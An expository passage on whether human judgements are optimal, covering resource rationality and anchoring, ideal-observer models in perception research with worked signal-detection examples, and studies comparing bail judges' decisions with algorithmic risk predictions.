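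The bus experiments partly meet this requirement, because the researchers set the penalties themselves instead of inferring them from the predictions. The chess studies by Howard and by Russek and colleagues also partly meet it, because they estimated the value of a second on the clock from the results of games. Neither approach measures the mental effort of concentrating, however. Cvetomir Dimov, another commentator, explained that effort and other mental limits are difficult to measure because every psychological experiment involves several mental processes at once, and researchers can't easily isolate one of them. He recommended building a model of the whole mind and testing it on many tasks.

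Even with accurate figures for how much time and error matter, researchers could not always tell whether people had found the best method. If each step adds 2 to the total loss, anyone who stops after 9 to 13 steps has a total loss within 1 unit of the minimum, but the remaining error varies from 13.4 to 5.5. Lieder and Griffiths recognise that evolution and learning would favour the best method only slightly over others that work almost as well. A researcher could therefore find large differences in bias between people who are all using their time about equally well.

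### Mistakes that efficiency does not excuse

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus doubted that the effort of thinking could explain much of human error. In their commentary, they argued that the theory is empty if any feature of the brain can count as a limit, because whatever people do is then the best they could have done. If the theory refers only to specific limits, such as time and memory, they thought it conflicts with everyday experience, since people drive drunk and parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords. Lieder and Griffiths had suggested that careless beliefs do little harm when they concern subjects that hardly affect people's lives, such as astronomy, but that can't explain mistakes that kill the person who makes them.

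These examples are not decisive, since a method that works well on average can occasionally fail badly, as the mail sorter does when the next letter arrives early. A better argument comes from their point about memory techniques, such as imagining the items on a list at places along a familiar route. Ordinary people can remember much more after learning these techniques, so their brains could have run a better program all along. Whether their usual way of remembering is suboptimal depends on whether the option set includes methods that take weeks of practice, and whether the criterion counts the time and effort of that practice.

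Another commentator, the philosopher Matteo Colombo, asked why anyone ought to meet the resource-rational standard. Lieder and Griffiths are not entirely clear on this point. At one point in the article they deny that they are offering a new standard for assessing human judgements, but later they call resource rationality "a more realistic normative standard" and suggest that researchers reserve the term "cognitive bias" for violations of it.

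Philosophers have defended expected utility and the rules of probability with arguments that Colombo thinks may not apply here. One of them, the Dutch book argument, is that a person with incoherent beliefs can be led to accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Anchoring can expose people to similar losses. Suppose a painting is worth 500, and its owner always adjusts her first guess in 11 steps. She will value it at about 491 if she starts from 400 and at about 509 if she starts from 600. A dealer who controls her first guess could buy it from her for 492, sell it back for 508, and keep the 16. Her method is the best use of her time if she only wants a rough valuation, but it fails a coherence standard. If she often meets such dealers, her errors are more expensive than she supposed, and she should think longer.

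Colombo also considered defending the standard by arguing that it helps people survive and reproduce. Researchers would then have to show that people who come closer to it survive and reproduce more successfully. Relying on the same cost-benefit calculation that defines the standard would be circular. He also asked how far people can fall short of the standard before they count as irrational. The planners who achieved 86% of the best trade-off were suboptimal by this standard, but we can't conclude from that figure alone whether they were irrational.

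The criterion must also specify whose losses count. Psychologists have found that anchors influence criminal sentences. A judge who stops adjusting after 11 steps saves her own time, while the defendant bears most of the remaining error. If she counts only the harm an error does to her, stopping there may be optimal. If including the defendant's loss doubles the weight of each unit of error, she should have taken 14 steps, and stopping at 11 was suboptimal.

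## Judgements of perception: what the ideal observer assumes

In a typical perception experiment, a person watches dots on a screen and says whether they are drifting left or right. The researcher decides how often each answer is correct and what a correct answer earns, and can estimate how noisy the person's senses are. From these, the researcher can calculate the best performance possible with those senses. An *ideal observer* is an imaginary person who performs that well, and psychologists compare real people with it. Many have concluded that people come near it. In 2006, for example, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert described human perception as "close to the Bayesian optimal".

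Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, collected the evidence against this view. They found reports of suboptimal judgements in every kind of perceptual task for which researchers can work out the best performance. They argued that psychologists should stop asking whether perception is optimal, because the answer depends on unstated assumptions. The journal printed 27 commentaries with the article, and several commentators wanted to keep the benchmark.

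### Four components

The ideal observer combines what the senses report with what was already known, using Bayes' theorem, and then chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss. Rahnev and Denison divide this into four components:

- The *likelihood* is how probable the observer's internal response would be if a given stimulus had caused it. The same stimulus causes a different response each time, because the senses are noisy.
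- The *prior* is how probable each stimulus was before the observer looked.
- The *cost function*, another name for a loss function, gives the cost of each answer for each stimulus.
- The *decision rule* determines which answer the observer gives after each internal response.

Write *x* for the internal response, *s* for the stimulus and *a* for the answer. The optimal decision rule is

δ(*x*) = the *a* that minimises Σ over *s* of l(*s* | *x*) · π(*s*) · L(*s*, *a*)

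where l is the likelihood, π the prior and L the cost. Suppose that a response is twice as likely under leftward motion as under rightward motion. If the two are equally common and all errors are equally bad, the best answer is "left". If rightward motion is three times as common, the best answer is "right", because 3 × 1 is more than 1 × 2. If, in addition, it is four times as bad to miss leftward motion as to miss rightward motion, "left" is best again, because answering "right" now has an expected cost proportional to 2 × 1 × 4 = 8, against 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 for "left".

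To turn the formula into a benchmark, researchers have to fill in all four components. They usually assume that sensory noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and does not depend on earlier stimuli. They assume that the observer's prior and costs are the ones the experimenter set, which in most experiments means that the stimuli are equally common and the observer should get as many answers right as possible. They also assume that the observer calculates without error, so only sensory noise causes mistakes. For their review, Rahnev and Denison called any departure from these standard assumptions suboptimal, although they accepted that the assumptions can't be true everywhere.

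### One cut-off, two verdicts

Suppose Nina has to say whether dots are moving left or right. Leftward motion produces an internal response of −0.5 on average and rightward motion +0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Nina answers "left" whenever the response is below some cut-off. If the two directions are equally common and all errors are equally bad, the best cut-off is 0, halfway between the averages, and she would be right 69.1% of the time.

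Nina's cut-off is 0.5. She recognises 84.1% of leftward motions but only 50% of rightward ones, so she is right 67.1% of the time. Under the standard assumptions, her rule is suboptimal, with accuracy two percentage points below the maximum.

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give a formula for the best cut-off. When wrong answers earn nothing, it comes to

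c = ln[ P(left) · V(left) / (P(right) · V(right)) ] / d′

where P is the probability of each stimulus, V is the reward for recognising it, and d′ ("dee-prime") is the distance between the two average responses in standard deviations. For Nina d′ is 1, so a cut-off of 0.5 is best when the ratio in square brackets is about 1.65. With equal rewards, that means that leftward motion has a prior of about 62%. If 62% of the motions really were leftward, Nina's rule would be right 71.2% of the time, while the cut-off at 0 would still be right only 69.1% of the time.

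Her cut-off would also be best if the directions were equally common but recognising leftward motion earned 1.65 times as much. We cannot tell from her answers alone which explanation is correct, because the formula uses only the product of the prior and the reward. Asking how confident she is when the response falls exactly on her cut-off could help. If Nina expects 62% leftward motion, she should then think the two directions equally likely. If she expects equal numbers but cares more about recognising leftward motion, she should think it 62% likely that the dots moved right.

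### How people do

Averages over a group can hide a good deal of individual bias, because people who lean one way cancel out people who lean the other. Rahnev and Denison therefore looked at individuals, reanalysing an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. Each person made 480 judgements a day on four days. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person's answers departed significantly from an even split, and people tended to lean the same way from one day to the next.

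A statistically significant bias may reduce accuracy very little. With 480 judgements, somebody who answers "clockwise" about 55% of the time shows a significant bias. If the patterns were as hard to tell apart as Nina's dots, a cut-off that produced this share of answers would lower accuracy by only about 0.15 percentage points. The reanalysis is good evidence that most people are biased, but we can't tell from the number of sessions how many more answers they would have got right without the bias.

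The biases have several possible causes. People may fall back on one favourite answer when distracted or unsure. A preference for one of the two buttons does not fully explain the biases, because 12 of the 21 participants in another experiment were still biased when the researchers revealed which button stood for which answer only after the stimulus had gone. One stimulus may also produce more variable responses than the other. In that case, the best cut-off gives unequal numbers of the two answers, so people who look biased may be using the best cut-off.

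When one stimulus is more common or recognising it earns more, people usually move their cut-off in the right direction, but not far enough. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment by Aylward, Hales and colleagues in which people distinguished a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for recognising the high tone. The best cut-off was −0.4, which favours the answer "high". Healthy participants had an average cut-off of −0.13. For participants with anxiety or low mood, the average was 0.05, slightly on the wrong side of the midpoint.

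The tones were easy to distinguish, however, with average responses about 3.5 standard deviations apart. For the two clear tones, a cut-off of −0.13 would earn about 99.6% of the maximum and a cut-off of 0.05 about 98.7%. People who adjust their cut-off by watching what they earn could hardly notice such differences, which may be one reason they don't find the best position. Psychologists call this explanation the flat-maxima hypothesis. The bias was easier to see with an ambiguous tone between the other two. The experimenters scored this tone as high or low at random. "High" was clearly the better guess, but more than half of the anxious group leaned towards "low".

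Other findings are harder to reconcile with the standard assumptions. Tripling the payment for every correct answer should not change the best cut-off, yet larger payments make people more willing to report a faint target. People's judgements also depend on the previous stimulus even when the order is random. In everyday life, what we see now usually resembles what we saw a moment ago, so a prior that favours continuity may work well there but be wrong in the laboratory.

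People also have trouble balancing speed against accuracy. Suppose a session lasts 30 minutes, each trial takes 1.5 seconds plus the time spent deciding, and a correct answer earns one point. Suppose accuracy after *t* seconds is 0.9 − 0.4e^(−2*t*), so that it starts at 50% and levels off at 90%. An observer who decides in 0.4 seconds is right 72% of the time and collects about 682 points. One who takes a full second is right 85% of the time but collects only 609. In most experiments of this kind, people take too long. But when a miss could be disastrous and there is no hurry, as in screening luggage or looking for tumours, trained screeners and doctors still miss too many targets. They can do better. In two studies, people took longer and missed fewer targets after practising on a series in which targets were common and they received feedback.

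### Which rules are optimal for some prior

Nina's cut-off is optimal for a prior of 62%. A result in statistics called the *complete class theorem* generalises this. Rahnev and Denison state it without the conditions it needs, saying that for any likelihood, cost function and decision rule, there is a prior that makes the rule optimal. For example, an observer who confuses the two buttons, and so reports "right" whenever the response is below 0, is correct only 30.9% of the time whichever way the dots move. No prior makes this the best rule, because reversing the answers is better in both cases.

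The simplest version of the theorem assumes that the number of possible stimuli is finite, that observers may choose between rules at random, that losses have a lower limit, and that the set of achievable results includes its boundary. Under these conditions, every rule that no other rule dominates is optimal for at least one prior. With infinitely many possible stimuli, the theorem needs further conditions, and without them some undominated rules are only the limit of a sequence of optimal ones.

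With two stimuli we can see why the theorem holds. We can plot each rule as a point, with its error rate for leftward motion on one axis and its error rate for rightward motion on the other. Nina's rule is at 15.9% and 50%, and the midpoint rule is at 30.9% on both axes. An observer who tosses a coin to decide between two rules gets the average of their error rates, so the achievable points fill a region with no dents. A rule that no other rule dominates lies on the lower left edge of that region. We can draw a straight line through any point on this edge without cutting into the region. The slope of the line gives the odds of the two stimuli at which no other rule makes fewer errors on average than the rule at that point. The slope at Nina's point corresponds to a prior of 62% for leftward motion.

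A researcher who chooses the prior after seeing the behaviour can describe any undominated rule as optimal. This description has little content, since it establishes only that no other rule would have done better for every stimulus. Anchoring studies have the same weakness when researchers choose the penalty for mental effort to fit the data.

Fitting one prior to several tasks is more informative than fitting it to a single task. If Nina expects 62% leftward motion, her cut-off should move from 0.5 to 0.25 when clearer dots raise d′ from 1 to 2. If it stays at 0.5, she would need a prior of 73% for that cut-off to be optimal with the clearer dots, so no single prior makes her optimal in both tasks.

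Researchers have tested one well-known prior in roughly this way. Slow objects look even slower when they have low contrast, like a grey car in fog. Weiss and colleagues explained this in 2002 as the best guess of a visual system that expects most things to move slowly or not at all and relies on that expectation when the image is poor. Others then found that faster movements can look faster than they are at low contrast, the opposite of what this prior predicts. The explanation may still hold for slow movements, but it doesn't explain how people see speed in general.

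### The observer who closes her eyes

Rahnev and Denison discuss three ways to judge an observer's decisions. The standard approach requires observers to use the experimenter's prior and costs, which is demanding if their own prior comes from a lifetime of experience and they can't change it at will. We could instead hold observers responsible only for what they control, but it is often hard to find out what that is. Or we could accept whatever likelihood, prior and costs the observer has and judge only the decision rule.

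If we judge only the decision rule, an observer who closes her eyes and guesses is optimal, even though she will be right only half the time. She learns nothing about the stimulus, so her likelihood is the same for both directions, and with equal priors and costs neither answer is better than the other.

The cost function is just as uncertain. Some observers may want to limit their largest possible loss instead of their average loss. Others may care about time, boredom or energy, or about being right for its own sake. Rahnev and Denison say that a cost function that included everything that matters to an organism would have to cover its whole evolutionary history, and nobody could write that down at present. They conclude that optimality "is impossible to define in the abstract" and that general statements about whether perception is optimal are meaningless.

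Their conclusion is convincing for general statements, but we can still call a particular judgement suboptimal when the observer's eyes are closed. The example leaves out the option of looking. If the observer can only answer "left" or "right", a guess is the best she can do with her eyes shut. If she can also open her eyes, she could have been right 69.1% of the time, and guessing falls 19.1 percentage points short. We need to know her options before we can judge her, just as we needed to know Dr Jill's before judging her choice of drug.

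Rahnev and Denison think that comparing people with the best performance under a specific model can be extremely helpful, because a shortfall may reveal which component is wrong. But they criticise researchers for concentrating on whether the decision rule is optimal, adjusting the other components until it is, and stopping there. They would prefer to build "observer models" in which each component is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence, and eventually one standard model that predicts judgements in many tasks.

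### Can psychologists do without a criterion?

The commentators Yury Shimansky and Natalia Dounskaia replied that Rahnev and Denison still relied on the idea they wanted to abandon, because words such as "suboptimal" and "corrupt" make sense only relative to a criterion. If people fall short of the usual criterion, they argued, it probably omits something, such as the effort of processing information. They would add what is missing instead of giving up the criterion. They also pointed out that a biased judgement can be the best one when errors in one direction are worse. For example, someone jumping over a log in poor light is safer overestimating its height than underestimating it.

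To avoid choosing costs just because they fit the behaviour, Shimansky and Dounskaia proposed estimating the unknown costs from a small part of the data and testing the result on the rest, as Shimansky had done with reaching movements. This rules out costs that fit only the chance variation in a few trials, but it doesn't show whether the costs are the right explanation. If Nina's first hundred answers suggest that she values recognising leftward motion 1.65 times as much as rightward motion, that theory will predict her next thousand answers well, but so will the theory that she expects leftward motion 62% of the time.

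Antonio Mastrogiorgio and Enrico Petracca thought that Rahnev and Denison should have dropped optimality more completely, because sorting behaviour into optimal and suboptimal still makes the best possible performance the only standard. They recommended Simon's satisficing instead, and noted that a popular model of quick decisions already resembles it. In the *diffusion model*, evidence for one answer or the other builds up over time, and the person answers as soon as it reaches one of two boundaries. A boundary works much like an aspiration level. People differ in how close they set theirs to the position that earns the most, but all of them may be within a range that is good enough for the task.

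This describes individual differences more simply than calling some people optimal and others suboptimal, but we still need a way to set the range. If it includes every boundary that people use, nobody can fall outside it. We could include only the boundaries that earn at least, say, 90% of the maximum reward, but then we would need to know the maximum.

Joachim Meyer argues that whether to keep the benchmark depends on its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *descriptive* theories, which explain or predict what people decide, from *prescriptive* theories, which recommend what they should decide. Meyer agreed with Rahnev and Denison that researchers who want to predict judgements can do without optimality. But a hospital that wants to know how well its doctors detect tumours in medical images needs a benchmark. The consequences of each kind of error and the frequency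 of the disease provide a fairly clear one, and the hospital can respond to a shortfall by training its staff or changing its procedures. It might also give doctors software that analyses the images, though Meyer's research suggests that people often give such aids too little weight and their own judgement too much. If people fall clearly short of the benchmark and a machine can make the judgement by itself, he thinks it may be better to leave people out of the task.

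### The best rule for a noisy brain

The standard assumptions may also set the wrong benchmark, because they allow for noise only in the senses. Rani Moran and Konstantinos Tsetsos pointed out that noise also affects later stages, when the brain compares the possible answers and selects one. They showed in a simulation that the usual optimal rule is no longer the best once this later noise is included.

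Suppose the likelihoods are 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, the directions are equally common, and a correct answer wins a point while an incorrect one loses a point. The expected costs of the two answers differ by 0.2. If late noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 disturbs each cost estimate, the observer picks the less likely answer 32% of the time. Now suppose she first multiplies the smaller likelihood by 0.1, as Moran and Tsetsos did in their simulation. This distorts the evidence, but it widens the difference to 0.56, and she picks the less likely answer only 9% of the time.

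Given the late noise, an observer who underweights the weaker evidence does better than one who weighs it correctly, even though underweighting is a mistake under the standard assumptions. Tsetsos and colleagues had earlier found that the same kind of distortion can produce circular preferences, so it may also explain some failures of coherence.

Stocker's *Credo for optimality* distinguishes an *ideal* observer, limited only by the available information, from an *optimal* observer, which also has internal limits, such as the brain's limited capacity to represent what the senses detect. Stocker thinks it is too early to say whether perception is optimal, because psychologists have only begun to explore the internal limits. He would keep optimality as a working hypothesis and add constraints when it fails.

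Stocker gives an example from his own laboratory. A traditional Bayesian observer should see a tilted line as closer to the most common orientations than it is, because the prior pulls the judgement towards them. People's judgements are often biased away from them. Instead of calling these judgements suboptimal, Stocker and his colleague Xue-Xin Wei assumed that the brain represents common orientations more precisely to use its limited capacity efficiently. With that constraint, the observed bias is optimal. They also derived a previously undescribed relationship between the size of a bias and the smallest difference that people can detect. This relationship is more impressive than the explanation of the original bias, because researchers could have found it to be false, whereas some added constraint would probably have made the bias look optimal in any case.

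### What Rahnev and Denison conceded

In their reply, Rahnev and Denison attributed much of the disagreement to the commentators' use of "optimal" in several senses. Behaviour is *sensible* if it is generally adapted to a person's goals, limits and surroundings. All the commentators seemed to accept that people's behaviour is sensible. Behaviour is *locally optimal* if it is the best according to a particular model, and every experiment on optimality tests only this. Behaviour would be *globally optimal* if we could predict it perfectly by working out what is best, once we knew all the goals and limits that evolution and the environment had given the person.

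Rahnev and Denison illustrated global optimality with a child who can have one marshmallow now or two later. Either choice is sensible. A believer in global optimality must hold that one choice is best for that child, and that the child always takes it. They doubted that anyone could test this claim, and could not tell whether any of the commentators really believed it. They pointed out that the same behaviour is locally optimal under some models and locally suboptimal under others.

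They also accepted that assuming optimality can be a good way to find new hypotheses, provided that researchers test the hypotheses separately and do not then present the assumed optimality as a finding. They rejected Stocker's claim that optimality alone lets him make predictions before an experiment, because the predictions come from the whole model. Moran and Tsetsos had shown that the best rule changes when the model includes late noise.

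Rahnev and Denison corrected two points in their article. They had wrongly described Simon's bounded rationality as emphasising optimal decision rules. They had also listed two studies of speed and accuracy as evidence of suboptimality, although those studies mainly showed optimal behaviour. Another pair of commentators, Chambers and Kording, had surveyed 23 years of articles and found claims of optimality and suboptimality in similar proportions. Rahnev and Denison replied that the most visible journals seemed to favour optimality. In journals with an impact factor above 6, nine articles claimed that people were optimal, two that they were nearly optimal and one that they were suboptimal. These numbers are small, and nobody knows what the proportions would be if journals had no preference.

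### How close is close to optimal?

Patrick Simen, Fuat Balcı and colleagues conducted the two studies of speed and accuracy. In their commentary, Simen and Balcı reported that participants in one of the studies earned 97 to 99% of the maximum possible reward. The participants gave slightly too much weight to accuracy, but Simen and Balcı considered the resulting departure from optimality negligible.

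People were less successful when the difficulty changed. To earn the most in a fixed time, they should answer quickly when the stimulus is very clear, and also when it is so unclear that further looking hardly helps. They should slow down only for stimuli between these extremes. Most people don't speed up for the hardest stimuli, although the highest earners did. Simen and Balcı would not have thought to look for this pattern without calculating the best strategy. This is the best argument in the commentaries for such calculations, even when people turn out to be suboptimal.

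A figure such as 97% is difficult to interpret without knowing what a poor strategy would earn. Nina's results show how much depends on the way we score them:

| Way of scoring Nina | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of the most she could get | 97% |
| Improvement over guessing, as a share of the best possible improvement | 89% |
| Trials on which she gives the answer that her evidence favours | 83% |

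She goes against her evidence on 17% of trials, whenever the response falls between 0 and 0.5. This lowers her accuracy by only two percentage points because the evidence on those trials is weak, so the answer she rejects is only a little more likely to be right. Under the first scoring method, someone tossing a coin would score 72%.

Psychologists have often contrasted nearly optimal perception and movement with poor choices between gambles. But in *Perceptuo-motor, cognitive, and description-based decision-making seem equally good*, Jarvstad and colleagues (2013) compared pointing, mental arithmetic and gambles with stated odds on matched tasks, and people seemed about equally good at all three. If researchers who study perception count the points people earn, while those who study deliberate choice count departures from the best option, perception can look better even when people are equally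 good at both.

Estimates of sensory noise can also hide a shortfall. Suppose Nina corrects her average cut-off to 0, but it varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.5. She will be right about 67.3% of the time instead of 69.1%. A researcher who estimates her sensory noise from the same answers will find that they fit an ideal observer with noise of 1.12 instead of 1, and will conclude that she makes the best use of poor eyesight.

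Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, tried to avoid this error by measuring sensory noise in a separate task. Thirty people first judged the tilt of single ellipses. They then saw four ellipses together and said whether one of them was a target. Targets tended to tilt clockwise and the other ellipses anticlockwise. An ideal observer would calculate how many times more likely each ellipse was to be a target than not, giving less weight to ellipses that were hard to see. It would answer "yes" if the average of the four ratios was above 1. In some conditions the researchers also varied the tilts at random, so that even perfect eyesight would not have prevented every error.

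Participants' sensitivity (d′) was on average 18.1% below the best possible. A loss of that size would lower an unbiased observer's accuracy from 85% to about 80%. Stengård and van den Berg found no evidence that the shortfall depended on how noisy or uncertain the stimuli were. They also found that an "imperfect Bayesian", who follows the ideal rule but makes errors in the calculation, fitted the data better than the ideal observer or any of ten simpler rules, such as judging by the average tilt or by the most clockwise ellipse.

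Given that result, both sides could be partly right, because people may use roughly the optimal rule and still perform well below the optimum. But the imperfect Bayesian model uses one error term for several possible faults, including noise in the brain, mistaken beliefs about the task and poor weighting of the evidence. A person who misunderstood how often targets appeared could improve with better instructions, but someone whose brain adds noise to every calculation may already be doing as well as they can.

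## Bail decisions: looking for mistakes when the judge's aims are unknown

The psychologist running a perception experiment sets the reward for a correct answer, but nobody does this for a judge at a bail hearing. To assess how well she decides, an observer has to work out what she is trying to achieve. American police arrest more than 10 million people a year. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, where the average stay in New York City is about two months. Jail takes away defendants' freedom, affects their families and makes it harder for them to find work later.

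By law, the judge at a bail hearing must predict what the defendant would do if released, not decide whether the defendant is guilty. In most places, the judge considers the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. New York was one of a handful of states where judges were to consider only the risk of a missed court date, which lawyers call failure to appear.

These predictions are hard to check for two reasons. Court records show whether released defendants came back, but not whether detained defendants would have. Judges may also care about things the records or the law leave out, such as racial equality, the seriousness of the charge or the harm jail would do to a particular family.

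### Comparing judges with a prediction

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the records of 758,027 defendants whom New York City judges released or detained between 2008 and 2013. In the part of the data they analysed, judges released about 74% of defendants, and 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a program to estimate the risk of missing a court date from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, then tested it on cases that were not used in training.

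Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest. Of those released, 56% missed a court date, which suggests that the judges had not picked out the reliable ones. The judges might still have known the risk and thought it worth taking, since a judge who considers jail very harmful will release even risky defendants.

To test that explanation, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with stricter ones. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so within the same courthouse and period, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If all judges ranked defendants correctly and differed only in how much risk they accepted, a stricter judge would jail the riskiest of the people a lenient judge releases. They divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group could have drawn all the extra people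 it jailed, compared with the most lenient group, from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from there.

Compared with the most lenient group, stricter judges jailed 13 more of every 100 defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. If they had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing 6.3 more per 100, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing 13 more. These figures are fairly reliable because they concern only the jailing of people whom lenient judges released, and the records show what those people did.

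Estimating the effect of re-ranking every defendant is harder, because it means releasing some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the program could reduce missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. These estimates would be too high if judges had jailed some people for good reasons that were not in the file. The researchers found similar results even when they assumed that such reasons were very important.

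Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether judges' unrecorded information helps them. They trained a second program to predict whether judges would release a defendant, and then released defendants in order of that probability. This "predicted judge" had less information than the real judges but did much better. They concluded that whatever leads judges to depart from their usual pattern, perhaps a mood or a defendant's appearance, is mostly noise. A review of research on artificial intelligence and the courts, *Man and machine* (2026), similarly suggests that judges pick up irrelevant signals from the people and documents in front of them.

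Judges may still have reasons for individual departures. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) looked for simple rules that describe the decisions of judges in Harris County, Texas. Depending on the judge, the data could not explain between 2% and 33% of cases. When the researchers read the hearing records and forms for a sample of these cases, they found that every one involved an error in the data, a charge outside the county or a detail that the judge had mentioned but the data lacked. This doesn't contradict the New York finding, because a judge can have a reason that doesn't help predict whether the defendant will return to court. But the Texas cases are a reason not to treat every unexplained decision as random.

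### Aims that the data leave out

A program that beats judges at preventing missed court dates might do worse at something else they care about. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem *omitted payoff bias*. They chose bail partly because the law gives judges a narrow task. When sentencing, judges may also consider the risk of future crime, but retribution, deterrence and remorse matter too, and nobody measures them. A program that predicted future crime better than judges would therefore not show that their sentences were suboptimal.

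The researchers checked the omitted aims that seemed most likely. Following a program trained only on missed court dates would also have reduced every category of crime, including the most violent. A version of the program could also reduce the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. If a policy does better on every aim that judges might have, we can call their decisions suboptimal without knowing how they weigh those aims. But the argument covers only the aims that were checked. A judge who released a risky defendant because the defendant was his children's only carer would still look mistaken.

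The economist Ashesh Rambachan points out that comparing lenient and strict judges also assumes that they all have the same aims and equally good private information, and that their aims don't depend on the defendant's characteristics. Suppose a strict judge differs from a lenient one only in being tougher on defendants charged with violence. The extra people she detains will then include low-risk defendants with violent charges, even if she ranked everyone's risk correctly.

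### Two defendants and one threshold

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks whether any aims from a broad class could make a judge's decisions optimal. For example, a judge might release a defendant with a 40% risk of missing court and detain another with a 20% risk. We assume for now that these are the risks given everything she knows.

Let the loss from jailing someone who would have come to court be *J*, and the loss from releasing someone who doesn't come be 1 − *J*. If a defendant's risk of not coming is *r*, the expected loss is *r*(1 − *J*) from release and (1 − *r*)*J* from jail. Release is better whenever *r* is below *J*, so *J* is the highest risk the judge should accept.

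If the first defendant is charged with a minor offence and the second with a serious one, the judge may have made no error. She might think a missed court date is as bad as needless jail when the charge is minor (*J* = 0.5), but nine times as bad when the charge is serious (*J* = 0.1). The 40% risk is then acceptable for the first defendant, and the 20% risk is too high for the second.

If both defendants face the same charge, and everything else that may affect her aims is the same, a single *J* has to cover both. Releasing the first requires *J* to be at least 0.4, while detaining the second requires it to be at most 0.2, so no value of *J* fits both decisions. If she had detained the first and released the second, the expected number of missed court dates would have fallen from 0.4 to 0.2 and the expected number of needless detentions from 0.8 to 0.6. The total expected cost would have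 fallen by 0.2 whatever *J* is. We can therefore call her pair of decisions suboptimal without knowing how bad she thinks either error is.

### The inequalities

Judges often know things that aren't in the file. A defendant with a 20% risk on paper may have told the judge that he was leaving the country, so an observer can't conclude much from two cases. Rambachan compares groups instead, and divides the recorded features into those that may affect the judge's aims, *a*, and those that may affect only her estimate of the risk, *b*. The charge might belong to *a* and previous missed court dates to *b*.

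If the judge's beliefs are accurate on average, everyone she releases at a given *a* has a risk of at most *J*, counting what she knows privately. The share of released defendants who miss court is therefore at most *J* in every group. Everyone she detains has a risk of at least *J*, so the share who would have missed court is at least *J* in every group. For each *a*, the decisions must satisfy

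max over *b* of R(*a*, *b*) ≤ min over *b* of D(*a*, *b*)

where R is the share of released defendants who missed court and D is the *highest* share of detained defendants who could have missed it, given the available evidence. Rambachan proves that the condition works in both directions. If the inequalities hold, some aims and some private information would make all the decisions optimal. If any of them fails, none would.

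The test can detect mistakes only if two conditions hold. First, some recorded features must not affect the judge's aims. If all of them could, each kind of defendant could have a separate *J*, and almost any pattern of decisions would be optimal for some set of aims. Second, there must be some evidence about the detained defendants. Without it, D could be 100% everywhere, as it would be if the judge had perfect foresight and jailed only people who were certain to flee.

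The nearly random assignment of judges provides that evidence. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants of the same low-risk kind, and ignore chance differences between their caseloads. The lenient judge releases 95, of whom 4 miss court. Even if all 5 she detains would have missed it too, at most 9 in 100 defendants of this kind would miss court if released. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 1 misses court, so at most 8 of the 40 she detains, or 20%, would have missed it. Suppose she also releases people from a riskier group, and 40% of them miss court. If the low-risk and riskier groups share every feature that may affect her aims, she has ranked them wrongly.

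### How many judges err

In the 2022 draft of the paper, Rambachan applied the test to New York's 25 busiest judges, each of whom heard at least 5,000 cases between 2008 and 2013. Grouping defendants by every recorded feature would have produced 134,062 groups, with about four cases in each. He therefore trained a program on other judges' cases to predict the risk, and sorted each judge's defendants into ten bands by its predictions. For each judge, he compared released defendants from the riskier half with detained defendants from the safer half.

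| Features that may affect the judge's aims | Judges who fail the test | After correction for testing 25 judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction matters because, with 25 tests at the usual 5% level, one or two accurate judges could fail by chance. After the correction, five to eight judges still failed, depending on the features allowed. These are minimum figures, as a judge who passes may have made mistakes that the test could not detect. Letting more features affect a judge's aims can only excuse decisions, so the higher figure for felony charges can't mean that more judges were at fault. It probably arises because the test grouped the cases differently.

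Rambachan's statement that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes goes a little beyond this evidence, because the 25 busiest judges may not be typical. For example, their defendants had shorter criminal records than average.

The judges who failed seem to have reacted too little to differences in risk. Suppose one group misses court 80% of the time and another 20%, but a judge acts as if the figures were 67% and 33%. The odds of a missed court date are 16 times as high in the first group, but she treats them as 4 times as high. The clearest mistakes concerned defendants with very high or very low predicted risk.

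A failed test does not prove that the judge predicted badly, because she may have had an aim that the test ruled out. Suppose she releases a man with a 40% risk because jail would cost him his job, and detains an unemployed man with a 20% risk. If the test lets her aims depend on employment, the example no longer shows an error. Rambachan suggests three ways to justify leaving a feature out: other researchers usually do so, the law or social norms forbid judges to consider it, or the results stay much the same when it is included. The table illustrates the third, but only for race, age and the type of charge.

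If a feature is left out of the judge's aims for legal reasons, a decision the test calls a mistake may still serve the judge's own aims. For example, she may consider a man's job when the law tells her to consider only flight risk. If race is allowed to affect her aims, the test will not count a decision as a prediction mistake when racial prejudice could explain it, though few people would think the decision any better for that. This possibility is serious. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, also used the nearly random assignment of New York judges to estimate average misconduct risk by race. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions.

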